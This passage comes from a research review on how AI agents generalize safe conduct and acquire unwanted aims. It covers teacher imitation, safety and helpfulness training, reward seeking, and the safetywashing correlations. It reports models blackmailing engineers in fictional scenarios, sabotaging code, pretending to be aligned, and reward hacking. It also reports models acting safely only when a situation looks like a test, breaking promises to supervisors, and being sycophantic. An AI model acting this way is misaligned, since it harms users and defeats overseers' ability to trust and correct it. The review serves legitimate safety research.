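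Safety in this theorem is a form of robustness, because the safe controller is the one that copes best with disturbances. The theorem therefore suggests that robustness to disturbances can make it harder for an agent to generalize to new tasks.

### Imitating safe and unsafe teachers

Slutzky and colleagues then compared students that imitated a safe teacher with students that imitated an unsafe one. In one experiment, a simulated quadcopter had to fly to a target. The unsafe teacher considered only the target. One safe teacher also avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another had trained against an adversary that pushed the quadcopter with a force of up to a fifth of its weight. The students learned from flights to 30 targets, and the researchers compared their actions with their teachers' on flights to 10 new targets.

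In another experiment, the teacher, GPT-5.2, created and updated records in customer-management software through a browser. The safe teacher's instructions included seven rules, such as notifying the user before saving personal data and warning them before entering a phone number that didn't have ten digits. The unsafe teacher had no such rules. The student, a small Llama model with about one billion parameters, learned from demonstrations of 24 kinds of task and was then tested on 6 others.

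| Experiment | Teacher | Error on trained tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple system from the theory | Unsafe | 0.014% | 0.34% |
| | Safe | 0.022% | 40% |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.003% | 0.25% |
| | Safe (avoids the cubes) | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| | Safe (withstands pushes) | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| Customer management | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |

In the first two experiments, the error is the squared difference between the student's and teacher's actions, divided by the squared size of the teacher's action. In the third, it is the share of the student's actions that did not exactly match the teacher's. Errors on trained tasks were measured in situations the students had not seen, so the students had not just memorized their examples.

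In all three experiments, moving to new tasks raised the error much more for students of a safe teacher than for students of an unsafe one. In customer management, it rose by more than nine percentage points with the safe teacher and hardly changed with the unsafe one. This is the clearest evidence that skill can carry over to new tasks when safe conduct does not.

An agent can imitate its teacher imperfectly without causing harm, though. A quadcopter can deviate from its teacher's path and still avoid every cube. In the customer-management test, an appropriate warning in slightly different words would count as an error, and the safe teacher's student had more warnings to imitate. The student also never saw the seven rules and had to infer them from the teacher's actions, whereas an agent with the rules in its instructions would not need to. Slutzky and colleagues studied only imitation,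 so the results may not hold for agents that learn from rewards.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar problem in agents that learned from rewards and explicit safety limits. Their agents, which were not language models, recommended insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Policies trained with eight different methods stayed within the limits for the patients in training but often violated them for new patients, whose bodies handled insulin differently.

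Kwon and colleagues added a filter that forecasts each patient's blood sugar and discourages actions likely to push it too high or too low. For two of the stronger methods, this raised the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13% to 14% without retraining the policy. The improvement suggests that the policies lacked knowledge about the new patients but doesn't prove it, because the filter would discourage a dangerous action whatever the reason behind it.

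### Training agents to be safe

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies legitimate requests that an agent could carry out dangerously. It uses ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. In one task, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B found the existing order, guessed a dose of 1,500 mg twice a day, and entered it.

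Plaut began with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters that their developers had already trained for safety. The models were unsafe from the start, although he had expected them to behave safely at first and get worse after he trained them to be helpful. One of his two grader models gave them safety scores between 1.4 and 1.7 before that training. All 19 open-weight models he tested tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information.

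He then trained the four models on pairs of attempts at the same task, raising the probability of the safer attempt relative to the other. After this training, Qwen asked the user to confirm the new dose. A second round of training rewarded helpfulness in the same way. To find out how much of the safety gain survived, Plaut calculated

persistence = [Safety(S, H) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)],

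where S is safety training, H is helpfulness training, and "S, H" is one followed by the other. For example, if helpfulness training alone gives a safety score of 1.4, safety training alone gives 2.4, and the sequence gives 2.24, persistence is 84%. That was also the actual average across the four models, which ranged from 64% to 105% depending on the model and how far training could change it. In the reverse order, the average model kept only 4% to 11% of its gain in helpfulness.

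The safety gains also carried over to new tasks. Plaut trained on half of the 144 tasks, tested on the other half, and scored each model with a grader that had not rated its training data. This result is compatible with that of Slutzky and colleagues, who would predict that safety is harder to generalize than skill, but not impossible.

Safe behavior may have generalized here because the models learned a general habit of asking before acting, which varies little from task to task. If so, the theory of Slutzky and colleagues gives no reason to expect it to transfer badly. Knowing when to act and which precaution to take depends much more on the task. Consistent with such a habit, models that became safer across all of Plaut's training runs became less helpful almost in proportion (R² = 0.77), and training for both goals at once didn't remove the trade-off. GPT-5.1 scored well on both measures,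 so the trade-off can be avoided.

Plaut notes that his helpfulness training may have been ineffective, which would make the safety gains look more durable than they are. He also tested only one benchmark and one training method, on models much weaker than the strongest available. The 84% measures how much safety survived later training, so it doesn't measure how much would survive a move to very different tasks.

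### Conversations about dilemmas that change conduct with tools

In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.6-27B only on single-turn chat and tested it as an agent over many steps. They gave the model a document describing how it should behave, which it used to write dilemmas and grading criteria. The dilemmas came in pairs that differed in one important fact, such as whether the user had authorization. The model also judged its own answers. Zhang and colleagues trained one version to reproduce the best answers and another by reinforcement learning.

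AgentHarm measures how far an agent carries out harmful requests that require tools. Agentic Misalignment tests whether an email agent that is about to be replaced will resort to blackmail, leaks or murder when given the opportunity.

| Measure (%) | Before training | Trained on best answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
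| AgentHarm, harmless tasks (higher is better) | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Agentic Misalignment (lower is better) | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| Power-seeking responses (lower is better) | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |
| Difficult science questions (higher is better) | 85.2 | 82.0 | 84.2 |

The model became safer without becoming worse at harmless tool tasks, so it had learned more than general caution. When Zhang and colleagues removed the passages on helpfulness from the document, the score on harmless tasks fell to 66.8.

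Misbehavior on Agentic Misalignment almost disappeared, while the harm score on AgentHarm fell by only about a third. Agentic Misalignment may be closer to the training data because it also presents a dilemma. The result depended on the model reasoning before it acted. With reasoning turned off, the version trained on best answers misbehaved in 38.4% of Agentic Misalignment runs, compared with 3.8% with reasoning on. The original model misbehaved in 84.0% of runs with reasoning off.

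*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports evidence for both sides from Anthropic's models. Anthropic did nearly all of the safety training for its Claude 4 models in chat without tools. This had been enough for earlier models, which people used mainly for conversation, but the Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios when acting as agents.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the tests, with responses in which the agent behaved well, reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included careful reasoning about ethics, misbehavior fell to about 3%. Training instead on chat conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice worked just as well with about a tenth as much text. It also improved conduct more on a broader assessment that did not resemble the training data.

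The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and it almost never committed blackmail on that test. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. The blackmail test alone would not have shown this difference.

Kutasov and colleagues also added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training and made the system prompts more varied. The tools were never useful for the request, but the model's conduct in the agent tests improved faster. One explanation is that the presence of tools no longer distinguished the tests from the safety training. As in the maze experiments, it helped to vary a feature that the model might otherwise have relied on.

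OpenAI researchers also found transfer across subjects. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It improved on AgentHarm and a test of deceptive tool use, although the added training did not target tool use. It did worse by a statistically significant margin on three tests.

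In a stricter version, the added conversations were all about health, but the model still improved on most tests outside health. On coding problems that encouraged cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

Chat training can therefore change what a model does with tools, but Cartagena and Teixeira's results show that it often doesn't. The content of the training probably explains much of the difference. Refusing a request in chat teaches a model what to write, while working through a dilemma may teach it which considerations should decide an action. The SIGMA pairs may help because a model can't get both halves of a pair right by following a cue they share, which is also why distinguishing levels help a maze agent. However, none of Zhang and colleagues' main comparisons isolates the effect of the pairing.

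Some of the improvement may also come from models recognizing the tests, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Kutasov and colleagues reduced one form of this recognition by using models whose pretraining ended before the blackmail scenario became public. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe four new failures that have appeared in the strongest models since the first reports of blackmail, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

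### Wrong goals and missing skill at being safe

Many of these failures are unsafe but are not goal misgeneralization. The quadcopter student received its target as an input, and it erred because it did not know how the teacher would fly there safely. The diabetes policies had no information about how a new patient's body would respond. Both lacked the skill to act safely. The customer-management student is harder to classify, because it might have learned to give warnings only on familiar forms. If it completed a new task competently but skipped the warning, it would look more like it was pursuing a proxy goal.

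The models that refused in text and acted anyway are better candidates. Safety reminders cut Gemma's rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3%. Shah and colleagues would count this as a sign that Gemma could avoid most of those calls. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiments, such reminders raised the share of GPT-5.2 runs with no forbidden calls from 31% to 73%.

Some models also recognized the danger. An approximate keyword analysis found that in 222 of 254 unsafe runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the manipulation attempt in its written reasoning before going ahead. In one run, the model decided not to bypass security, then tried to read four passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools' access controls would block anything improper. This behavior could come from a mistaken belief about who was responsible for security rather than from a wrong goal.

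As with InstructGPT, however, the training feedback may have favored this behavior, since developers may have rewarded models for using tools promptly. The model that guessed the metformin dose was probably able to ask for it all along, since it did so after training on other tasks, but its original training may also have favored acting immediately.

Kutasov and colleagues considered whether feedback during Claude's training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. In situations that training didn't cover, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In a related test of research sabotage, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

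The blackmail case is the strongest candidate for goal misgeneralization among these cases, because the agent acted competently and the feedback was apparently correct. But unlike the CoinRun agent, which learned its proxy goal from reward, the blackmailing model seems to have learned its behavior in pretraining and taken its goal from the prompt.

### Skill and conduct in the same agents

Most of these studies don't measure how the same models perform under an ordinary shift, such as new customers or reworded forms, so they can't show whether more robust agents are also safer. Kwon and colleagues come close, since they tested the same policies on familiar and new patients. But keeping blood sugar in range was both the task and the main safety requirement, so a policy could hardly succeed at one and fail at the other.

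SIGMA provides a more limited comparison. Before training, the model scored slightly higher on difficult science questions than the version trained on best answers, yet it misbehaved about 20 times as often in the Agentic Misalignment test. A developer could not have predicted this difference from general ability scores. But these scores don't measure robustness, and the two versions might also have differed in robustness to ordinary shifts.

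In a comparison of many released agents, some would seem safe only because they rarely used their tools, as Command R did. Researchers would therefore need to record both whether each agent completed the task and whether it broke a safety rule. The customer-management environment already checks both automatically, so researchers could run many models there on familiar tasks, ordinary variations of those tasks and entirely new ones.

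## How training spreads unwanted aims to new situations

A customer-management agent that skips its warnings on an unfamiliar form fails to carry good conduct over to a new task. Training can also produce unwanted tendencies that carry over very well. Reinforcement learning makes answers that earn more reward more likely, along with any other traits those answers share.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. They give each pair of a prompt x and an answer a a score s(x, a) for some trait. For example, the score might be 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the model's average score. Let ω(x, a) be the probability of the pair after a training step divided by its probability before. The trait level then changes by the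 covariance of the two:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and one training step makes each of these 10% more likely and each of the others 10% less likely. The covariance between agreement and the relative change in likelihood is 0.05, so the trait level rises from 0.5 to 0.55. A trait can therefore spread without affecting the reward, as long as it tends to occur in answers that earn more reward. The equation is exact if an answer's score doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it.

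### Following a suggestion that is usually right

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which answered arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included an answer that another person had supposedly suggested. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of correct suggestions varied across training runs, from 10% to 90%.

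After training on 1,600 questions, each model answered 512 questions that came with wrong suggestions. To distinguish agreement from arithmetic errors, Soubki and colleagues asked each question with two different wrong suggestions and checked whether the model's answers followed them. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Estimates from the Price equation closely matched the changes measured during training.

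The reward was correct, so this is a better candidate for goal misgeneralization than most language model failures. It also shows how a robustness score can mislead. If the suggestions are right 90% of the time, a model that always follows them will score 90%, however hard the arithmetic is. It would therefore look very robust on a test with harder questions and equally good suggestions.

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer. Here, wrong suggestions in half of the training questions did not prevent it. One possible reason is that the model was poor at arithmetic, so following suggestions that were right half the time was better than guessing among four options, which is right a quarter of the time. If the model could not have learned the arithmetic with a little more training, Shah and colleagues would call this a capability failure.

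### Selecting one policy from a mixture

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, studied a model that already has several ways of behaving, so that training may only change how often it uses each one. They describe the model as a mixture of fixed policies:

π_w(y | x) = Σ w_i π_i(y | x),

where π_i(y | x) is the probability that policy i gives answer y to prompt x, and the weights w_i add up to 1. If policy i earns an average reward of r_i in training, the mixture earns r̄ = Σ w_i r_i.

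To keep the weights positive, they write each one as w_i = exp(η_i) / Σ exp(η_j), and assume that training changes the numbers η_i in the direction that raises r̄ fastest. Each then changes at the rate

dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − r̄).

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward shrinks to zero. If several policies tie for the highest reward, those that started with more weight grow relative to the other tied policies while the worse policies disappear. So if two goals earn the same reward in training, training can still widen any lead that one of them had at the start.

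With only two policies, the log-odds L of the first one change at the rate

dL/dt = 2p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂),

where p is its weight. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation of this form to forecast how common a language model's behaviors will become during reinforcement learning. It reports that combining a behavior's starting frequency with its advantage in reward improved the forecasts. Starting frequency matters because of the factor p(1 − p). With the same advantage, a behavior found in 1% of answers at first gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them.

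In their main experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues used Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model, and multiple-choice science questions. Each prompt began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", but the questions were the same under both. The researchers wrote examples for two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and Bob did the reverse. Every answer began with the policy's name. After training on 1,500 of these examples, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the rest, regardless of the label.

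They then applied reinforcement learning with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B. Training with label B instead had the opposite effect.

The questions were identical, so the fall to zero was not a loss of skill. The model answered new questions well under label A, so a robustness test that changed only the questions would have missed the failure. In another version, the unhelpful policy was to choose the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. A model can do this consistently only if it knows the right answer, so a more skilled model would score lower under the untrained label. This is closer to goal misgeneralization than refusing is, because the model uses its skill to give wrong answers.

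Training on more labels did not solve the problem. In a test with six labels and 20 policies that each answered under three of them, reinforcement learning on three labels selected the one policy that answered under exactly those three. Accuracy under the other three labels fell to zero. Barzdukas and colleagues also used years as labels and updated a model as time passed. Training on questions marked 2025 and then on questions marked 2026 improved accuracy for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero.

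The researchers had put these policies into the model, and they describe the setup as deliberately simple and artificial. Most of the experiments also used explicit labels and had the model state which policy it was following. The researchers saw the same pattern when they removed some of these features one at a time, but found it difficult to remove them all at once. The experiments show that this kind of failure is possible, but they don't show that it is common in models whose policies developed on their own.

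### Siding with the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores a language model's answers. Suppose one model tries to do what its developers intended, while another tries to give the grader whatever it rewards. They will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell such models apart by changing what models believed about the grader and measuring whether their behavior changed.

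They did this by training models on synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as though some invented fact were true. One set of documents implied that the grader preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, and that users preferred ordinary loops. A second set implied the reverse. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. They then calculated

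grader gap = rate₁ − rate₂,

where rate₁ is how often the first copy uses list comprehensions and rate₂ is how often the second copy does. If the first copy uses them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that sides with users would have a negative gap.

The documents need to describe a second party whose preference is the opposite of the grader's. If they described only the grader, a model might use more list comprehensions because it inferred that users liked them too, or just because it had read so much about them. The researchers also had reason not to state the grader's preference in the prompt, since the model might disbelieve it, or recognize the prompt as a test and do what it thought the testers wanted.

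*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 programming evaluations, later versions tended to side more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents instead set two other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little during the run, so the models had not just become more responsive to any stated preference.

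The change also affected honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they implied that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the earlier version, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The gap between the two rates is therefore more informative than either rate.

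To check the method, Højmark and colleagues tested models whose aims they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided with the party it had learned to please. Another version of the model had learned to cheat on tests for reward, and its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

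The result may not hold for every training run. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with released versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues describe reward seeking as something a model may show in some settings and not others, so a difference between two models with different training is not surprising. The measurement can also fail. In one of the paper's selected examples, a model sided with users because it predicted that graders would reward that.

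Reward seeking makes it hard to infer a model's aims from its benchmark scores. A reward seeker that works out what a benchmark's grader rewards can score well, even in a situation designed to separate a proxy goal from the intended one. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model may still behave badly when it believes nobody is checking. The maze mouse had no information about who was scoring it, so a level that separated the two goals was a fair test of its goal.

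### Why varied training may favor reward seeking

Developers can often remove a proxy goal by adding situations in which it fails, such as mazes with the cheese away from the corner. But a model that correctly anticipates its grader earns a high reward in every training situation, so training cannot penalize its strategy. Højmark and colleagues conclude that a wider range of training situations may not remove reward seeking.

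More variety in training might even encourage unwanted aims to spread to new situations. Most arguments about why training makes some traits more common are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures behind such changes, to make these arguments easier to test.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, deals directly with variety and suggests that more varied training makes reward seeking more likely to emerge. It classifies each of a model's attempts at a task by whether the model reasons about how to earn reward. In one environment, let p be the share of attempts that use such reasoning, S their average reward, and L the average reward of the other attempts. The overall average is

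pS + (1 − p)L.

Training changes p roughly as in the equation for two policies, with S − L in place of r₁ − r₂. Each skill also improves faster the more often the model uses it, and both have the same maximum. In a single environment, reward seeking can win if it earns more at the start and the direct approach doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also win with no initial advantage if it improves fast enough.

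The number of environments matters because practice in one can help in another. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 steps, divided equally among N environments, and each step in one environment is worth c steps in every other. In each environment, a skill then gets the equivalent of

(1,000 / N) × [1 + c(N − 1)]

steps of practice. With one environment, every skill gets 1,000. With 100 environments, a trick that is useful only where the model learned it (c = 0) gets 10, while a skill that carries over halfway (c = 0.5) gets 505. *Physics of RL* likewise assumes that transferred practice adds up, although it lets training continue until the skills stop improving instead of fixing the number of steps.

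In one version of the toy model, reward seeking takes over once the number of environments passes a threshold. The rarer reasoning about reward is at the start, the higher the threshold, and each tenfold decrease raises it by about the same factor. Simulations in which the environments differed gave a similar result, as long as reasoning about reward improved performance on average and carried over to new environments at least as well as direct skills did.

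Neither condition is certain to hold in practice. One reader of *Physics of RL* suggested that aims specific to a task might make the best strategies for it easier to find. Another noted that if reward seeking adds little to a model's existing skill in each environment, improving that skill may be easier than learning to seek reward. The toy model also treats the two skills as independent, but a model that reasons about its grader still has to be able to write the code. *Physics of RL* acknowledges this and suggests that reward seeking would win more easily in a more realistic version.

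A further objection is that variety also favors harmless general strategies, such as arithmetic or trying to do what the user intended. If the grader were always right, seeking reward and following the user's intentions would earn the same reward, and the outcome could depend on which aim was more common at the start. If the grader rewarded the wrong answer in 2% of environments, a model that followed the grader would earn more than one that followed the user's intentions, so training would favor reward seeking.

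Varied training data was the most reliable source of robustness to natural shifts in image classifiers. In the maze games, it also corrected the agent's goal when it included mazes with the cheese away from the corner. Varying a language model's training data could likewise make the model more robust and remove many narrow proxies, but also make it more likely to seek reward. A high robustness score would then be evidence against some wrong goals but a possible sign of reward seeking.

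Researchers could test this prediction by combining two existing methods. They could train copies of one model for the same number of steps, some on a few environments and others on many, then measure each copy's accuracy under ordinary shifts and its grader gap. If the toy model is right, the copies trained on many environments should have larger grader gaps even if the grader made no mistakes.

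### When the reward or the data are at fault

Reward seeking counts as goal misgeneralization only if the grader scored correctly throughout training. If the grader sometimes rewarded cheating, the model may have learned what it was rewarded for. OpenAI's researchers might be able to find out which of these happened in o3's training, but outsiders can't.

The cause is clearer in emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad conduct makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their work in 2026. OpenAI describes a growing body of such research, including work on models that learned to write insecure code. The initial failure was in the data, because the training examples showed bad conduct, but the bad behavior spread surprisingly far beyond those examples.

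Soubki and colleagues propose that unwanted traits spread in this way because they occur together. For example, if a model is more likely to write insecure code when it answers like a malicious person, training that makes such code more likely also makes other malicious answers more likely. The same mechanism could spread good conduct, which may be why the training by Jagadeesh and colleagues improved behavior in subjects it did not cover. OpenAI reports that those gains also persisted under adversarial pressure.

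In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks also misbehaved in other ways. They first taught the model about ways to cheat, through synthetic documents or prompts, and then trained it by reinforcement learning in environments that Anthropic had used to develop its own models. The model cheated for reward, as the researchers expected, but it also cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. When it acted as a programming agent, it tried to sabotage work, including the code for the study.

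The first stage of this failure was reward hacking, because the environments rewarded cheating. The researchers then applied ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but continued to misbehave in agent tasks. This second stage is more like goal misgeneralization, because good conduct in chat earned the same reward whether the model had learned to behave well everywhere or only in chat. Likewise, answering under label A earned reward whatever the model did under label B.

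Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give reasons to expect this gap. A chat prompt usually describes a situation briefly and states the important facts, while an agent may have to find them among irrelevant emails, files and other material. An agent also acts through tools over many steps instead of giving one written answer. Their main argument is about safety tests, but they extend it to alignment training. They concede that the case is preliminary. Kutasov and colleagues describe some chat training that succeeded, so the gap is not inevitable.

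The Anthropic researchers also found remedies, according to Intelligibberish's *Anthropic's Own Research Shows How AI Learns to Lie and Sabotage* (2026). One was safety training on more varied scenarios, which makes it harder for a model to tell tests from real use. Another was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct disappeared. The reason is unclear, though the instruction makes cheating consistent with what the developers asked for. Højmark and colleagues, however, describe this kind of instruction as a partial remedy that can still lead to unwanted generalization.

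The first remedy is compatible with the prediction that variety encourages reward seeking, because the two involve different kinds of variety. Adding agent tasks to safety training separates "behave well in chat" from "behave well", much as moving the cheese separates reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. More programming environments with the same weaknesses would instead give the model more chances to practice cheating.

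Ordinary performance scores may not show that training is spreading an unwanted aim to new situations. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* studied language models in four controlled environments with small loopholes in the reward or the evaluation. The models learned shortcuts such as behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test, or altering a score that the environment left exposed. In some cases, normal performance stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove.

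## Evidence from released language models: benchmark correlations and incidents

Training experiments can show that a model scores well despite having an unwanted aim, but not how often this happens in the models that companies release. The obvious way to find out is to compare many released models. The closest existing comparison, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), concerns general capability rather than robustness. It examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

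### One number for capability

Ren and colleagues started from 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results in a table B with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. If PC₁ is the list of weights, the capability score of model i is

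(B · PC₁)_i,

the sum of its rescaled results, each multiplied by the weight of its benchmark.

With only two benchmarks that correlate positively, both weights would be about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41. A model one standard deviation above average on one and equally far below on the other would score 0, because the differences cancel out and can't be seen in a single score. In the real data, this score captured 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

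For each safety benchmark, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their safety scores. This measure compares only how the two scores rank the models. It is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. The researchers reversed some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They also correlated safety scores with the amount of computation used in training, which they knew or could estimate for 21 of the models.

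Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. For comparison, they note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral judgments | 82.2% | 81.6% |
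| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives chat answers that a grader model rates highly | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives chat answers that people vote for | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful choices in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |

The more capable models scored higher on tests of moral knowledge but were more likely to give users the answers they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge mostly measure capability, while tests of behavioral tendencies may measure something else. They warn against assuming that a new test fits this pattern without checking.

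"Safetywashing" describes the correlations for MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy as low because a company can't raise those scores just by making a model more capable. But for prediction, the strength of a correlation matters as much as its sign. The correlation between capability and the sycophancy score is −66.8%, so capability predicts sycophancy about as well as one capability benchmark typically predicts another.

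These figures are imprecise because they come from only 26 models. If the models were independent, a rough 95% interval would be −84% to −38% for sycophancy and −74% to −14% for MACHIAVELLI. Several models come from the same families, so the true uncertainty is larger. All date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than the best models of December 2026. Companies can also train against sycophancy directly, which could weaken or reverse the relation.

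Small changes in a test can greatly alter its correlation with capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has some questions whose text states the answer and others whose text leaves it open, so that a model should decline to guess. Scores on the first kind had a 76.8% correlation with capability, and scores on the second had a −37.3% correlation. Measures of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, also varied widely. One measure correlated with accuracy at 20.1% and another, the Brier score, at 95.5%. The Brier score also depends on how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which accurate models do better. Researchers studying robustness and goal misgeneralization would therefore have to choose their safety test as carefully as their robustness measure.

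### Is goal misgeneralization a separate thing?

Ren and colleagues doubt that distinguishing goal misgeneralization from other misgeneralization is useful. They list the distinction among "dubious intuitive arguments" for alignment research, alongside equally plausible arguments on the other side. They complain that researchers rarely test such distinctions. In their own tests, alignment with human preferences, measured with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, mostly tracked capability. They conclude that many of the proposed distinctions make no practical difference.

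Those two benchmarks are poorly suited to settling the matter because they score how much people or a grader model like an answer. A model whose goal is to help will usually give the same well-liked answer as one whose only goal is approval. If a test has no situations where these goals lead to different answers, we would expect its scores to correlate highly with capability whatever goals the models have. Ren and colleagues partly concede this when they write that if dangerous edge cases persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them.

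Their own sycophancy result also suggests the distinction has some basis, because the models' behavior got worse as they became more capable. It isn't a clear case of goal misgeneralization, though, since human raters may have preferred answers that agreed with them, in which case the models learned what their training rewarded.

Their demand for measurement is still fair and also applies to robustness. They say that robustness to distribution shift may not be distinct enough from general capability as a research area, although they accept that some methods have made models markedly more robust without necessarily making them more capable. In image classification, ordinary accuracy likewise explained much of the apparent robustness.

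### How capability can create a correlation

Suppose researchers measured robustness in a set of chat models and found that it correlated with capability at 0.9. This figure is invented for the example. Suppose also that capability correlates with resisting sycophancy at −0.67, as it did for Ren and colleagues, and that robustness and resistance have no other connection. With every quantity rescaled to a standard deviation of 1,

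robustness = 0.9 × capability + e₁
resistance = −0.67 × capability + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are unrelated to capability and to each other. The correlation between robustness and resistance is then

0.9 × (−0.67) ≈ −0.60.

In this example, making a model more robust without changing its capability would have no effect on sycophancy, although someone who saw only this number might conclude that robustness training makes models sycophantic. The same calculation for ETHICS gives 0.9 × 0.82 ≈ 0.74, so robustness would also appear to promote moral knowledge.

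Researchers can correct for capability with a partial correlation, which estimates how two quantities are related among models of equal capability. If r is the raw correlation between robustness and resistance, the partial correlation is

(r − 0.9 × (−0.67)) / √[(1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.67²)] ≈ (r + 0.60) / 0.32.

The partial correlation controlling for capability is zero when the raw correlation, r, is −0.60. If r were −0.45, the partial correlation would be about 0.47, meaning that among equally capable models, the more robust ones would tend to resist sycophancy better, even though the raw correlation was negative.

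A partial correlation must lie between −1 and 1, so with these two links to capability, the raw correlation r must lie between about −0.93 and −0.28. It is negative however strongly robustness protects against sycophancy, so its sign doesn't show whether there is a specific connection between the two.

The correction depends on an accurate measure of capability. In the example, robustness and resistance are connected only through capability, so the partial correlation should be zero. If the capability score correlated at 0.9 with true capability, the partial correlation would instead be about −0.24. The formula also assumes linear relationships. A weak partial correlation among a few dozen models would therefore prove little.

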